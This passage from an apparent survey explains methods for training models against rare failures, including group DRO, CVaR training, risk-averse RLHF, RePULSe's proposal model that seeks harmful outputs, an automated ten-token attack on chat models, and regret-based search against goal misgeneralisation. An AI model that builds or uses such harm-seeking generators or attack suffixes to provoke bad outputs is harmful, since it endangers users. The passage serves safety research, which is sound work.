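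Memorisation also hurts accuracy more on small groups, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The next table compares the methods after tuning. Equal sampling draws from every group equally often, so it is uncorrected oversampling with fixed rates. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

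| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling gives most of the benefit. On MultiNLI it is worse than ordinary training by both measures, apparently because it gives the rare group too much weight. Group DRO avoids this by reducing a group's weight once the model handles that group well.

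In principle, a developer could look for better fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, the robust solution is always among the best solutions for some fixed weighting. But finding that weighting is as hard as solving the robust problem. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and a suitable weighting may not exist. In their illustration with two examples, the robust solution has a loss of 0.6 on its worse example, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

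The smallest groups in these tests made up about 1% of the data, which is far more common than 1 in 10,000. The method also needs a group label for every training example, so it can't target a scenario that nobody has thought to label.

### Weights in networks that fit all their data

The need for regularisation fits an earlier, more general finding that the effect of weighting can fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weighting had a clear effect early on, but for most ratios the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Predictions from networks trained with very different class weights then differed about as little as predictions from networks that differed only in their random starting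 point. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

The loss function explains why. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a comfortable margin m, the standard loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. If the network can classify every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, and eventually 5.5 is a negligible part of them. Theory for simple linear networks predicts that the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Where that boundary lies depends on where the examples are and not on how much each one counts.

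Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters, which keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They objected that using the penalty makes the strength of the weighting depend on an apparently unrelated setting, with no obvious way to choose its value.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, replied by explaining mathematically why the effect fades. According to later findings summarised in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still improve performance on new data when training stops after a finite time. The benefit depends on how the weights change the margins and how well they balance the training data against the data in use.

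The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. On CelebA, equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 83.3% in networks with tuned regularisation and early stopping, the conditions under which Byrd and Lipton would expect weights to matter. A developer who doubles the weight of a dangerous scenario and then trains until the loss is near zero may get much the same network as without the extra weight.

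The implications for reinforcement learning are less clear. Byrd and Lipton thought their results cast doubt on importance weights there too, particularly when a policy learns from recorded data. But if a simulator keeps generating new episodes, the network has no fixed set of examples to memorise, so the weights may keep their effect for longer.

### Preference training of language models

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a person or another model preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an existing model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Its loss is an average over pairs, so a type of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 pairs has very little influence on training.

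Ramesh and colleagues adapted group DRO to this setting as Group Robust Preference Optimization. Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated and widely used training algorithm. A group could be a set of users with similar preferences or a dangerous type of request. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on answering questions about European financial rules, training alternates between improving the model and shifting weight towards groups with high loss. It also scales the weights by group size so that small groups aren't disadvantaged. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts the same alternating scheme to speech recognition, with languages as the groups.

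Not every robust method for preference training helps with rare scenarios. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects against unreliable labels. If the estimated probability that people prefer the first response is q, the method trains on the least favourable probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q × (1 − q)) ≤ ρ

where ρ sets the amount of caution. With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.05, that probability could be as high as 0.80 or as low as 0.60, whichever gives the current model the greater loss. This makes the model less sensitive to mistaken labels, but a rare type of request still makes up the same small share of the pairs.

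*TPO* (2026) combines the two kinds of protection, preparing the model for changes in the mix of groups, the prompts within each group, and the preference labels. Ordinary DPO can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses without limit. *TPO* proves that its protection against label errors removes this incentive, so the best gap is finite. By the argument about margins above, this may also help keep the gap from growing so large that the group weights lose their effect.

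Memorisation is a particular danger here because the rare group may be tiny. If 10 of 100,000 pairs concern a dangerous request, a large model can easily memorise all 10. Their loss then falls to almost nothing and the algorithm shifts weight to other groups, even if the model still answers new dangerous requests badly. The C/√n adjustment would add 0.32 × C to the loss of the small group and only 0.003 × C to that of the large one, so the small group would keep its extra weight for longer. More examples of dangerous requests would probably help more than this adjustment. A developer also needs to test each group on pairs left out of training, because the Waterbirds networks classified all their training pictures correctly.

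### The case for the average and the case against

Researchers disagree about whether average reward is the right goal. Ciosek and Whiteson state that they aim to maximise expected return more efficiently, not to propose a risk-averse goal. On this view, the average should include crashes, with a penalty that reflects how bad they are. If ordinary training neglects crashes, the reason is that it samples them too rarely, and the proper fix is to oversample them and correct the average for the oversampling.

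The main argument for maximising average reward is that it limits what a developer will give up for a small gain in a rare scenario. Suppose a change raises reward from 0.50 to 0.51 in a scenario that occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes, but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60 in all the others. Under group DRO, this change is an improvement because it raises reward in the worst group. It would raise the average only if the gain in the rare scenario were about 300,000 times as large. If every possible policy does badly in some scenario, group DRO can also keep sacrificing performance elsewhere for tiny improvements there.

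The argument against using average reward is that it depends on how often the rare scenario occurs, which is too uncertain. Policy A has a lower average than policy B, which earns 0.895 everywhere, if the scenario occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes, but a higher average if it occurs in 1 of 25,000. A developer needs about 25 occurrences to estimate the frequency with a standard error of 20%. At 1 in 10,000, that takes about 250,000 recorded episodes, and the frequency may change when the system moves to another city. Oversampling the scenario in a simulator doesn't help, because the importance weight that corrects for oversampling depends on the natural frequency. If the estimate of that frequency is ten times too low, the scenario counts for a tenth of what it should. Frank and colleagues assumed that the frequency was known, and expected that learning it from data might be difficult in practice.

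Assigning a number to harm is also difficult, even when everyone agrees on what happened. Siew and colleagues note that the same server failure may be a nuisance to one user and a danger to another, and that users differ in how much they will pay to prevent it. They let each user set a risk tolerance between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the system will act on a policy trained without regard to failures instead of the cautious one. This avoids retraining for every user, but a user who chooses 0.5 gets each policy half the time rather than a moderately cautious policy all the time.

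An intermediate goal is to maximise the lowest average reward over a range of plausible frequencies for the rare scenario. Suppose a developer thinks the scenario occurs in somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 episodes. Policy A averages 0.799 at the first frequency and 0.899 at the second, while B averages 0.895 at both. The developer would choose B, giving up at most 0.004 in average reward. The same range would rule out the bad trade above, because the improvement in at most 1 of 1,000 episodes wouldn't make up for losing 0.30 in all the rest. A range can be too wide, however. Sagawa and colleagues warn that protecting a model against a very broad set of conditions can make it prepare for implausible ones, and they define groups partly to avoid this.

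A supporter of the average could reply that the developer should assign probabilities to the possible frequencies and use their mean. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely, the mean is about 1 in 2,000, and B is again the better choice. The two approaches then differ only when nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities, which is most likely for scenarios that have never occurred. Both approaches still need an estimate of how severe the harm is, because the range covers only the frequency. Group DRO needs this estimate too, since it compares the losses of different groups, and a grader that understates the harm in the dangerous group will make another group look worse.

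## Training on the worst outcomes instead of the average

Group DRO requires a developer to label the dangerous scenario in advance. A developer who can't do that can rank episodes by reward and train on the lowest-ranked ones. The usual goal is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### The average over the worst fraction

CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction α of episodes:

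CVaR(α) = mean of R over the episodes with R ≤ q(α)

Here R is an episode's reward and q(α) is the α-quantile, the highest reward among the worst fraction α of episodes. If several episodes tie at that reward, only enough of them count to fill the fraction. CVaR equals the average reward when α = 1 and approaches the lowest possible reward as α approaches 0.

Take a new pair of policies, each with a record of 1,000 episodes:

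| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | 990 episodes | 930 episodes |
| Reward of 0 | 9 episodes | 70 episodes |
| Reward of −50 | 1 episode | None |
| Average reward | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −5 | 0 |

A has the higher average, but B has the higher CVaR at 1%. A's ten worst episodes are the loss of 50 and the nine zeros, which average −5, while B's ten worst all score 0. At 10%, A's worst 100 episodes include 90 successes and average 0.40, while B's are 70 zeros and 30 successes and average 0.30. A has the higher CVaR at any fraction above 6%.

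The fraction therefore has to be smaller when the failure is rarer. Suppose that A lost 50 only once in 100,000 episodes and still scored 0 in 0.9% of them. Its worst 1% would then average about 0.05, so A would still score higher than B. The developer would need a smaller fraction, such as the worst 0.1%, where A averages −0.5 and B still averages 0. A developer who has never seen the failure doesn't know how small a fraction to choose.

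*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) points out that maximising CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem. CVaR is the lowest average that reweighting the episodes can produce if no episode counts for more than 1/α times its natural share. Training on the worst 1% therefore prepares a policy for a world in which any scenario may be up to 100 times as common as it was in training. A's loss of 50 occurs once in 1,000 episodes but counts as if it occurred once in ten. CVaR applies the same limit to every episode, whereas a developer who maximises the lowest average over a range of frequencies has to name a scenario and give a range for it.

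### A threshold that training can learn

The cut-off between the worst episodes and the rest moves whenever the policy changes, which makes CVaR awkward to optimise directly. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a form that replaces the ranking with an adjustable threshold t:

CVaR(α) = maximum over t of [ t − (1/α) × mean of max(t − R, 0) ]

The second term penalizes each episode for how far it falls below t. For policy A and α = 1%, a threshold of 0 gives 0 − 100 × 0.05 = −5, the correct value. Thresholds of −10 and 2 give lower values, −14 and −104. The α-quantile is always one of the best thresholds.

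Training can adjust t and the policy together. The slope of the expression with respect to t is 1 − p/α, where p is the share of episodes below t, so t rises when p is less than α and falls when p is greater. For any fixed t, training the policy only requires maximising the ordinary average of a modified reward, which ignores differences above t and magnifies shortfalls below it.

If training also penalises a model for departing from its starting point, developers can even find the threshold first. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, do this for models that generate images and molecules. They choose the t that maximises

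t + λ × ln( mean of exp( −max(t − R, 0) / (λ × α) ) )

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the mean runs over samples from the original model. This is a search over a single number with only one peak. One ordinary fine-tuning run then finishes the job, with −max(t − R, 0)/α as the reward, where an earlier method needed a whole series of runs. But a failure that is missing from the original model's samples has no influence on the threshold.

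CVaR needs no scenario labels because none of these formulas includes a scenario. The drawback is that the tail contains whatever scores lowest. If 1% of episodes are hopeless and every policy earns −60 in them, they fill the worst 1%, and A's loss of 50 is left out of the calculation. The grader also has to give the harm a low score. If its lowest possible score were 0, A's worst 1% would average 0, the same as B's.

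### Discarded episodes and ignored successes

The standard way to train on CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α and update the policy on those alone. With a batch of 400 and α = 1%, four episodes determine the update. Updating on 400 episodes, as ordinary training does with the same batch, would require running 40,000.

Greenberg and colleagues identified a second problem, which they call blindness to success. The update for each episode is proportional to R − q(α), which is zero or negative for every episode in the tail, so training makes the actions in bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces the actions in good ones. If all the episodes in the tail have the same reward, R − q(α) is zero and the policy stops changing.

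The main example is a maze in which reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a total of 32. A short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard imposes a penalty that averages 32 points. The penalty averages only 6.4 points over all episodes, so the short route has the higher average reward. But for a policy that always takes the short route, the penalty in the worst 5% of episodes averages about 76 points, and the long route is better by CVaR.

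Standard CVaR training never learned the long route. The agent sometimes took it in up to half of a batch's episodes, but none of those episodes fell in the worst 5%, which were the only ones used for training. In most updates, the worst 5% were all episodes in which the agent wandered around without reaching either the guard or the goal. These all scored −32, so there was no difference in reward to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a policy is unlikely to escape this situation. If a quarter of its episodes tie for the lowest reward, and training uses the worst 5% of batches of 400, its chance of escaping within a million updates is less than 1 in 10 million.

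Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts:

1. The fraction starts at 1, which is ordinary training on the average, and shrinks steadily to α over the first 80% of training. The policy therefore learns from successes before it concentrates on failures.
2. A sampler changes the settings of the environment, such as how often the guard appears and how much he charges. After each batch, it shifts towards the settings that produced the lowest rewards. Importance weights correct for the shift, and 20% of episodes still use the original settings in case the dangerous ones change.

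If the sampler could draw exactly from the tail, it would cut the variance of the updates by at least a factor of 1/α, which would make up for the discarded episodes. Real samplers only approximate the tail. In the maze, the agent trained with only the shrinking fraction took the short route, because early training on the average favoured it. With only the sampler, the agent failed to learn from its successes. It learned the long route only when trained with both.

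Greenberg and colleagues also trained a car to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver braked hard in about 4% of episodes, and the training aimed to improve the worst 1%. In that worst 1%, CeSoR's losses were 28% lower than those of the alternatives. It kept a longer distance and avoided the rare crashes of the policy trained on the average. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on the worst 1%, which it was meant to improve. In a third test, the task was to rent servers to handle user requests. CeSoR kept five servers running and added more during surges, while the policy from standard CVaR training rented eight at all times.

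### Tail training for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) uses the same method, except that it maximises the mean penalised score over only the lowest-scoring answers in each batch. As in CeSoR, training starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the worst fraction, but there is no sampler that seeks out bad conditions.

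They tested the method mainly on GPT-2, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and hostile comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the prompts whose own text scored worst. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Original GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

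With three training runs per method, the improvement over ordinary RLHF on film reviews is only about two standard errors, but the improvements on toxicity are much clearer. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on film reviews in a single run. The gains came with a slight loss of fluency. GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

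These results concern difficult prompts more than rare failures. Chaudhary and colleagues compared final fractions from 20% to 40% on film reviews, and an average over hostile prompts doesn't show how often the model wrote something extreme.

A company might want different amounts of caution in a medical assistant and a story-writing tool. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes α as an input, so that users can set it without retraining. The objective is

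mean over fractions α and prompts x of CVaR(α) for the answers to x

A small second network, trained alongside the language model, predicts the Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold for each prompt and fraction α. The parameters that respond to α add about 1% to the model's size.

Liu and colleagues trained at fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested at the values in between. Most of their results come from Pythia-70M, a very small model, but they also ran experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The next table shows Pythia-70M's scores on Safe-RLHF, a set of tests for harmful answers. Each column gives the mean score of the worst answers, and higher scores are safer.

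| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Trained separately for each column | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each fraction. The model trained on the worst 10% did too, so on this test a developer could have chosen the most cautious setting with almost no loss in performance. Adjustment helped more on film reviews, where the cautious model scored 0.79 over the worst 80% of answers and the adjustable one scored 0.90, although results varied widely between runs. When another language model judged the safety of the Safe-RLHF answers, it preferred those from the separately trained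 models in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons.

The objective of Liu and colleagues computes a tail for each prompt and then averages over prompts, which limits the kinds of failure it can give extra weight. Of the two imaginary models that each fail once in a million queries, one produces its failure at random and could do so after any prompt. Training on the worst 10% of answers to each prompt makes that failure count ten times as much as in the average. The other model always fails on one prompt in a million. That prompt's worst answers are no worse than its average answer, so the failure counts no more than before. Ranking answers across a whole batch, as Chaudhary and colleagues do, gives extra weight to both kinds of failure if they appear in the batch, but even ten times the weight has little effect when a failure is this rare.

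### Hard questions as the tail

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, use a tail objective to improve reasoning, where the low-reward cases are questions the model can't yet answer. Their objective is

(1 + ω) × α × (mean of the worst α) + (β − α) × (mean between α and β)

where ω sets the extra weight on the worst cases. They use α = 20% and β = 80%, so the best fifth of results has no influence on training.

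A grader that marks each answer right or wrong gives only two possible rewards, too few to form a useful tail. Ren and colleagues therefore put five questions in a bundle and use the number of correct answers, from 0 to 5, as the reward. Bundling also addresses a weakness of Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with other answers to the same question and so gives no training signal when all of them are wrong. In a bundle, those answers still affect training, but the extra signal depends on how the model did on the other four questions, so it can't show which wrong answer was closest to being right.

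After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.65% on six difficult mathematics tests, compared with 40.41% for Group Relative Policy Optimization and 43.87% for DAPO, the strongest alternative. The biggest gain over DAPO, from 26.6% to 33.3%, was on a 30-problem contest, where it amounts to two more correct answers. On two easier tests, the average rose only from 67.75% to 68.25%. Without bundling, the average on those two tests fell to 65.80%.

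During training, Ren and colleagues' objective produced almost the same average reward as Group Relative Policy Optimization but clearly better performance on the worst cases, an improvement that average reward hides. However, the failures in these worst cases are common and harmless, and the experiments did not test safety.

### RePULSe: a second model that looks for bad outputs

All these language-model methods run short of failures to learn from as the model improves. CeSoR avoids this by changing the environment, but a language model has no setting that makes it give bad answers. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce outputs that would earn a low reward and that the main model might still give. It then trains the main model to make those outputs less likely.

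For a given prompt, let p(y) be the main model's probability of output y, and r(y) its reward. RePULSe defines a target distribution proportional to

p(y) × exp(−β × r(y))

where β controls how strongly it favours low rewards. Suppose an output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of −5, while all other outputs earn 5. With β = 1, the bad output's weight goes up by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the rest. It makes up about 69% of the target distribution. The factor p(y) keeps the search relevant, because gibberish that the main model would never write gets almost no weight however low its reward.

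Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the second model, called the proposal model, learns to approximate it. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The proposal model generates several outputs for each prompt, and the reward model grades them.
2. An update moves the proposal model closer to the target distribution.
3. Each output from step 1 gets an importance weight, its target probability divided by the proposal model's probability of producing it. The weights for a prompt add up to 1.
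4. The main model generates its own outputs, which the reward model also grades.
5. The main model receives one combined update, which raises the average reward of its own outputs and lowers the log-probability of the weighted outputs from step 1. A constant sets the balance between the two aims, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

Zhao and colleagues train the proposal model to cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. A proposal model that kept repeating one reliable insult would earn very low rewards, but it would teach the main model to avoid only that insult.

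In the earlier two-outcome model of fading signals, the new term lowers the log-odds of failure by an amount proportional to s − p, where s is the failure's share of the target distribution and p is its probability. While s stays high, each tenfold reduction in p takes about as many updates as the one before, instead of ten times as many. But in the example above, s drops to about 2% once the bad output's probability reaches one in a million, and learning slows again. A target that included only outputs below a reward threshold would keep s at 100%, but it did worse in limited tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that such a target gives the proposal model nothing to learn from when no sample falls below the threshold.

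#### The two-token experiment

In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were short, they could go through all of the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens and calculate the exact probability of a bad output, rather than estimate it from samples.

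Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. The word list was separate from the classifier, so learning to exploit the classifier's errors can't alone explain the result.

#### Larger models and equal sampling budgets

Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. SmolLM, with 135 million parameters, wrote up to 20 tokens, and Llama 3.2, in a version with 1 billion parameters, wrote up to 100. They counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a strict cut-off of −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama.

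RePULSe needs samples from two models in each round, which roughly doubles the computing time. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe therefore made two passes through the prompts while the other methods made four, and its main model received half as many updates.

On new prompts, RePULSe still gave a better trade-off between average score and the probability of bad outputs. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only among versions that rarely gave bad outputs. RePULSe also outperformed a version of itself that drew its bad examples from the main model, so the separate proposal model seems worth using. Both models also appeared to resist an automated attack better when trained with RePULSe. The attack added ten tokens to a prompt to provoke a bad answer, and counted as a success if any of 1,000 answers was bad.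 It was tested on only ten prompts.

The equal budget favoured RePULSe because Zhao and colleagues used a strong penalty for departing from the original model, so training had nearly converged and the other methods gained little from their extra passes. With a weaker penalty, RePULSe could beat the other methods when each made two passes, but it was far behind them when they made four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win with enough computing power, but they haven't tested it at that scale. Counting samples also leaves out the memory that a second model takes up.

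These larger experiments used the same reward model to train the main model and to identify bad outputs, so they can't show whether RePULSe reduced harms that the reward model misses. They also don't measure very rare failures, because the test of the 1-billion-parameter model used only 10,000 outputs per training run.

RePULSe may be harder to scale up for models that are already well trained, because if the original model almost never gives a bad output, the proposal model may have few examples to learn from. Zhao and colleagues leave better ways of exploring to future work. They also warn that a capable proposal model would be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it, because its training rewards harmful outputs. Anyone with the same tools could build a similar model by reversing the sign of an ordinary reward, but a developer who uses RePULSe would have to create such a model and keep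 it secure.

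## Searching for the scenarios in which a policy fails

RePULSe searches for bad answers to prompts that a developer supplies, but a search can also generate the scenarios themselves. One process proposes scenarios, the policy trains on those in which it does badly, and the search starts again against the improved policy. Christiano's idea of a learned adversary that searches for catastrophes works this way. Oversampling requires the developer to name the dangerous scenario, and training on CVaR requires waiting for it to appear in a batch. This kind of search requires neither, but it must be able to generate the scenario, and the quantity it maximises must be high in that scenario.

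### Low reward or regret

The obvious target is low reward, but it leads the search to hopeless scenarios. Take three mazes in which a robot has to reach a goal:

| Maze | Best possible reward | Policy's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for low reward picks the third maze, where the policy has nothing to learn. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward obtainable in the same scenario, so a search for high regret picks the second maze.

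Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a search for low-reward scenarios in simulated mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes that the search stored, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ones. Policies trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely earned a reward to learn from.

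Dennis, Jaques and colleagues had seen something similar with a simulated hopping robot in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). An adversary pushed on the robot's joints, and the researchers gradually raised its strength over the first 300 rounds of training. At full strength, an adversary that minimised reward made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero from then on, but an adversary that maximised regret kept the task feasible.

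A scenario can have high regret even if the policy cannot prevent the accident. If a crash is unavoidable but braking reduces the loss from 100 to 10, a car that fails to brake has a regret of 90, provided that the grader scores the two outcomes differently.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, however rare. The proof assumes that a single policy can succeed in all of these scenarios, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group. For example, suppose every success earns between 0.8 and 1 and every failure between 0 and 0.2. A policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret above 0.2. A policy that fails in a solvable scenario has a regret of at least 0.6 there, so minimising the largest regret rules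 it out.

### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best policy

Outside simple tasks, nobody knows the best reward obtainable in a scenario, so the search has to estimate it. PAIRED, a method by Dennis and colleagues, compares the policy that the developer wants to improve, called the protagonist, with a second policy that learns alongside it, called the antagonist. A third model, the adversary, designs the scenarios.

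1. The adversary builds a scenario, for example by placing the start, the goal and the walls of a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. Training updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the antagonist's rewards are 0, 0.7 and 0.8 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If neither agent can reach the goal, the estimate is 0.

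When quick solutions earn more, this target also favours scenarios just beyond the protagonist's ability. If the protagonist fails in two mazes, and the antagonist earns 0.9 in the short one and 0.5 in the long one, the short maze has the higher regret. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained policies in hand-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. PAIRED's policies solved 40% of trials in a labyrinth and 18% in another difficult maze. Policies trained against a search for low reward solved 10% and 0%, and those trained in random mazes solved none in either. If all the models reach an equilibrium in which neither side can improve, the protagonist's largest regret is as small as possible, but training several models against one another doesn't always reach that equilibrium. Another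 limitation is that the regret estimate is zero whenever both the protagonist and the antagonist fail, even if a solution exists.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method that doesn't design scenarios. It keeps a store of those that have already come up, usually called levels, and repeats the ones that seem most useful. At each step the algorithm either draws a new scenario at random or replays a stored one. In the version that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes, the store has a fixed size and keeps the scenarios with the highest scores. The probability of replaying a particular scenario is

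(1 − τ) × its share of the rank weights + τ × its share of the total waiting time

where the rank weight is 1 for the highest score, 1/2 for the second highest, 1/3 for the third and so on. Waiting time is the time since the last replay, and τ sets its influence, so that old scores don't go unchecked for long. With three stored scenarios, the lowest-ranked one has 18% of the rank weight. If it also accounts for 70% of the waiting time and τ is 0.1, its chance of replay is about 23%.

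The score stands in for regret. One choice is the size of the policy's prediction errors. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the error at a single step as

δ = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward at that step and V is the policy's own forecast of the reward still to come. Large errors suggest that the policy has something to learn, but an outcome that depends on chance also produces them. Another choice is the highest reward that the policy has ever achieved in the scenario minus its current average there. This needs no second policy, but it underestimates regret if the policy has never found a good solution.

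According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), level replay adapts faster than PAIRED, but its original form does not guarantee robustness. The paper modifies the method so that it does. The robust version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use scores new scenarios but trains the policy only on replayed ones.

### A theorem about learning the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study policies that remain capable in rare scenarios but pursue the wrong goal there, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In their example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner runs there skilfully and ignores the cheese.

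A scenario is "telling" if a policy can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose more than C in true reward. In all other scenarios, any policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one, so training there never discourages the wrong goal. Let a be the share of telling scenarios in training and b their share in use. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so it may end with any policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best.

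According to the first theorem, if a ≤ ε, some policy counts as near-optimal in training but pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use, where it falls short of the best average by more than b × C.

The proof is that the policy loses nothing in ordinary scenarios and at most 1 in telling ones, so its average in training falls short of the best by at most a, which is within the tolerance. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 of 10,000 training mazes, ε is 0.001, and C is 0.5. The mouse that goes to the corner loses at most 0.0001 on average in training. If 90% of mazes in use are telling, it loses more than 0.45 on average in use.

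The theorem shows only that maximising the average permits such a policy. Whether training produces one depends on which near-optimal policies the network tends to learn, and the theorem doesn't model that.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, the aim of making the largest regret as small as possible. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best on every mix of scenarios, including the mix in use. This bound doesn't depend on a or b. The policy can see the whole maze, so a single policy could in principle act perfectly in every scenario and have no regret anywhere. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each scenario. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of more than C in some telling maze, which rules it out whenever C is at least ε. Conversely, any policy whose average reward is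 within ε of the best on every possible mix has a largest regret within ε of the smallest achievable.

The search doesn't have to be perfect. If it always finds scenarios whose regret is within 0.02 of the largest, and ε is 0.01, the guarantee weakens from 0.01 to 0.03.

Minimising the largest regret gives less protection when the policy can't tell which scenario it is in. Suppose two rooms look identical, but only the left door is safe in one and only the right door is safe in the other. If choosing the wrong door lowers the reward by 1, any policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the rooms. Minimising the largest regret then gives no reason to reduce a regret of 0.4 in an unrelated scenario. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined rule that would then reduce the remaining regrets.

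Both theorems describe idealised training, and the remedy depends on two practical assumptions. The first is that the developer can generate scenarios that expose a wrong goal and train in them, although nobody has to know in advance which scenarios those are or what the wrong goal might be. The second is that the reward is correct in those scenarios. If the grader rewarded running to the corner, a search for regret would reinforce the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may well be wrong in unusual cases, and leave that problem to future work.

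### How the theorem held up in grid worlds

The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. The researchers varied the share of telling mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also ran training with no telling mazes and with only telling mazes. They then tested every policy on telling mazes. The last column shows roughly the smallest share at which ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes led to the intended behaviour.

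| Task | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
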